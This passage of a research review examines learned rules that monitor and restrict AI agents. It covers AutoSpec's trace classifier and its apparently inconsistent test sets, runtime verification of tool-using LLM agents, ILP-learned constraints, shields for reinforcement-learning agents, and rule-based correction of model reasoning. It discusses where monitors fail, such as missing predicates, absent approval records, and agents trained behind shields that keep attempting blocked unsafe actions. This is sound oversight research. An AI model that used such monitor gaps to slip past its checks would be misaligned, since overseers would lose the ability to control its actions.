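#### Which traces did AutoSpec see?

The paper states that these scores come from traces that AutoSpec had not learned from, but its own figures cast doubt on this. On code, AutoSpec had two false alarms and a precision of 0.960, so it must have correctly flagged 48 unsafe traces. It missed none, so its test set contained 48. The experts' rules missed one unsafe trace and had a recall of 0.974, which implies a test set with 38, as do the other baselines' figures. AutoSpec and the baselines therefore don't seem to have been tested on the same traces, so the rise from 0.698 to 0.980 is not a reliable measure of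 the improvement.

For robots, every row of the table covers all 52 unsafe traces, so none can have been set aside for learning. Ma and colleagues also report AutoSpec's F1 scores on the traces it learned from, 0.980 and 0.933, which match those in the table. The table therefore most likely gives AutoSpec's scores on its own training data.

The safe code traces are also a poor guide to how often AutoSpec would interrupt ordinary work. Ma and colleagues generated them by prompting a language model, GPT-5.1-Codex, for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so this probably made the safe traces easier to recognise. The prompts can't have worked perfectly, because the experts' rules still raised 31 false alarms.

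A separate experiment gives better evidence. AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. On code, the rules raised no false alarms and missed about one in 12 unsafe traces, for an F1 score of 0.957. On robots, the F1 score was 0.842, with a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.889. For a test of 30 robot traces, these figures most likely mean that the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and flagged 4 of 12 safe ones. A household robot that raised false alarms on a third of safe tasks would be very annoying to use.

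#### How much did ILP contribute?

Without ILP, AutoSpec ranked predicates by how many errors they covered, and it stopped after two rounds with an F1 score of 0.203 on the code traces it learned from. With ILP, it scored 0.980 on those traces, and the full run took only 20 seconds.

This shows that ILP beats a simple ranking, but not that the task needs ILP. The predicates are yes-or-no properties of events, so the data would fit in an ordinary table. Ma and colleagues didn't test a decision tree, which they argue would be less suitable because AutoSpec has to make small, traceable edits to existing rules.

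Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the classifier's explanations in four scenarios. On a five-point scale, they rated the rules higher for interpretability (4.97 against 3.45), ease of modification (4.83 against 2.73) and trust (4.80 against 2.77). These ratings are encouraging, but the participants weren't asked to predict what the rules would block, and nobody checked whether their suggested changes would have worked. The study also left out the experts' original rules, so it can't show whether AutoSpec's edits make rules harder to read.

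### The limits of the predicates

A rule can respond only to what its predicates detect. AutoSpec can combine its predicates in new ways, but it can't add one, just as ILP couldn't find a rule about filing times when nobody had recorded them. The remaining errors show where a new predicate might help. One way to find it is to ask an expert to explain those errors, as in argument-based machine learning.

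Predicates also depend on what the trace records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs of language-model agents. Each rule requires approval before a certain type of risky action, such as a deletion or payment. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking tasks, where payments are routine, they flagged 79%.

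The logic could express the rules precisely, but these recordings rarely included approvals. A rule such as "no payment without approval" then becomes "no payment", and a list of keywords would have worked as well. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. They propose a standard format for traces that would include the missing information. Better records may therefore help an overseer more than a better rule learner would.

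Making the rules less strict can also reduce false alarms. *ShieldAgent* (2025) learns a weight for each safety rule, because some rules may be inaccurate or matter less for certain actions. But a rule with a finite weight no longer guarantees that the action it forbids won't happen.

### Learned restrictions on reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They may try dangerous actions while learning, so researchers have long used rules to restrict what the agents do.

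ILP can learn such rules. Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, used Popper to learn when a car on a motorway shouldn't change lanes. One of the rules was:

`rlc_isUnsafe :- right_isBusy; not(right_isValid).`

The semicolon means "or", so moving right is unsafe if there is a car or no lane on the right. Popper found this rule among 38 candidate predicates in under half a second, and it was 100% accurate. But Popper probably recovered a rule the researchers already had in mind, since they used their own knowledge of driving to define and label the example situations. They labelled 768 of the 1,024 situations unsafe. That is three-quarters, exactly the share this rule would give if all four combinations of its two conditions were equally common.

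*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2023) used symbolic rules to filter the actions of a neural driver. The driver had no collisions during training, and in tests it had far fewer collisions and lane violations than one trained without the rules.

Rules with variables can also carry over to larger problems. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts write rules about useful actions, or the agent learns them in small scenarios. The rules' conditions use predicates such as whether a key and a door have the same colour.

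#### Learning what experts avoid

People often follow restrictions that they never write down. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such restrictions from demonstrations. It looks for a rule that every demonstration obeys but the agent's earlier attempts often break. The agent then trains under this rule, and *ILCL* uses the new attempts to look for a better one. The rules can refer to time, such as "keep the peg in contact with the surface until it is in the hole". Cho and colleagues note that earlier methods, including one based on ILP, mostly learned simpler rules. *ILCL* had the fewest violations in four simulated tasks, and one learned rule also worked on a real robot.

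Demonstrations don't show why experts acted as they did. If every demonstrator happened to walk around a table on the left, the rule "never pass on the right" would fit the data perfectly. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) gives experts more influence by having them describe the expected behaviour in general terms. Its shield blocks unexpected actions, and it improved the planner's performance in two tests. But such a shield could also block a good action that the experts hadn't thought of.

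#### When the agent has to recognise the conditions

The rules of a puzzle are easy to write, but an agent that sees only a picture of the puzzle can't apply them until it can read the picture. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) give the agent the rules and let it learn to recognise when they apply. In their version of sudoku, the agent sees handwritten digits and may not repeat a number in a row or column. A network estimates which digits are on the board, and a logical circuit excludes impossible boards, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The program then sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

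The network learns only from whether each move broke a rule. Nobody has to label the digits.

By the end of training, the agent with the rules broke a rule in 2.5% of games on the largest board with handwritten digits. An agent that received a penalty for each violation broke a rule in every game. Across all 16 puzzles that Han and colleagues tested, the agent with the rules had violation rates between 0.1% and 6.1%, while the penalised agent's rate was above 99% in 14 of them. These rates exaggerate the difference between the agents, because one bad move is enough to count as a violation and the penalised agent usually failed to learn the puzzle at all. The program blocked every move it classified as forbidden, so the remaining violations must come from misreading the board.

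*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to photographs of real robots. Experts write rules such as "a fragile cup near the edge of the table is unsafe", and a network learns to recognise "fragile" and "near the edge". If the network assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule's condition has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

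The training labels can apply to the whole rule instead of to each predicate, which saves work but can leave the predicates ambiguous. Two predicates with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.72 whichever has the higher value, so an overseer can't tell from the label for a single picture which predicate the network has misjudged. Training on several rules that share a predicate should help, but an overseer would still need to test whether the "fragile" predicate identifies fragile objects.

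#### What does an agent learn behind a shield?

An agent whose shield blocks every unsafe action may never learn to avoid those actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed the shields from agents after training. Agents that had received no feedback about blocked actions committed more violations than agents trained without a shield. Giving agents a negative reward for blocked actions improved their learning.

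*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also notes that an agent unaware of its shield may keep attempting unsafe actions, so an overseer shouldn't treat a clean record behind a shield as evidence that the agent would be safe without it. The paper proves that training behind a shield can still lead to the best safe behaviour, as long as the shield prevents every violation, blocks no more than it has to and stays in place after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) builds the rules into the agent's policy as a layer that gradients can pass through, so the agent can learn from the rules directly.

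### Repairing a language model's reasoning

Rules can also check the steps of a language model's written reasoning. In July 2026, Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tried this on stories about families, in which a model has to work out how two people are related. Popper learned a table of facts from the models' own reasoning about short stories, such as:

`compose(father,sister,aunt).`

In words, your father's sister is your aunt. The program then checks the model's reasoning on new stories:

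1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The program compares each step that combines two relations with the table. It leaves the step alone if the table has no entry for that pair.
3. If a step is wrong, the program corrects it and deletes everything after it.
4. The model continues from the corrected step, and the process repeats until no errors remain that the table can detect.

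The table shows the share of correct answers for stories that require 8 to 10 steps. In the middle column, the model only extracted the facts from the story, and a program combined them.

| Model | Model alone | Program combines the facts | Model with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 18.7% | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 19.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 14.4% | 42.2% | 62.7% |
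| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 75.1% |

Corrections helped every model, especially the small ones. They also worked better than leaving all the reasoning to a program, because one missing fact can keep the program from reaching an answer. Even so, GPT-5.4 was wrong about a quarter of the time. The table can detect a wrong combination of relations, but it can't guarantee that the model interpreted the story correctly.

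The experiment provides little evidence about ILP itself. After Popper learned its table, Chen and Ma checked it against the correct one and added any missing entries, but they don't report how many they added. The entries contain no variables, so a person who knows the names of family relations could have written them all. The corrected models also had several attempts at the later steps, while the uncorrected models had one. A fairer comparison would have let the uncorrected models try again without telling them what was wrong.

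Chen and Ma acknowledge that the method works only if the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The gains suggest that the answer often did depend on it in these stories. Chen and Ma also expect law and science to be much harder, because relations there are less clear-cut and harder to extract from text.
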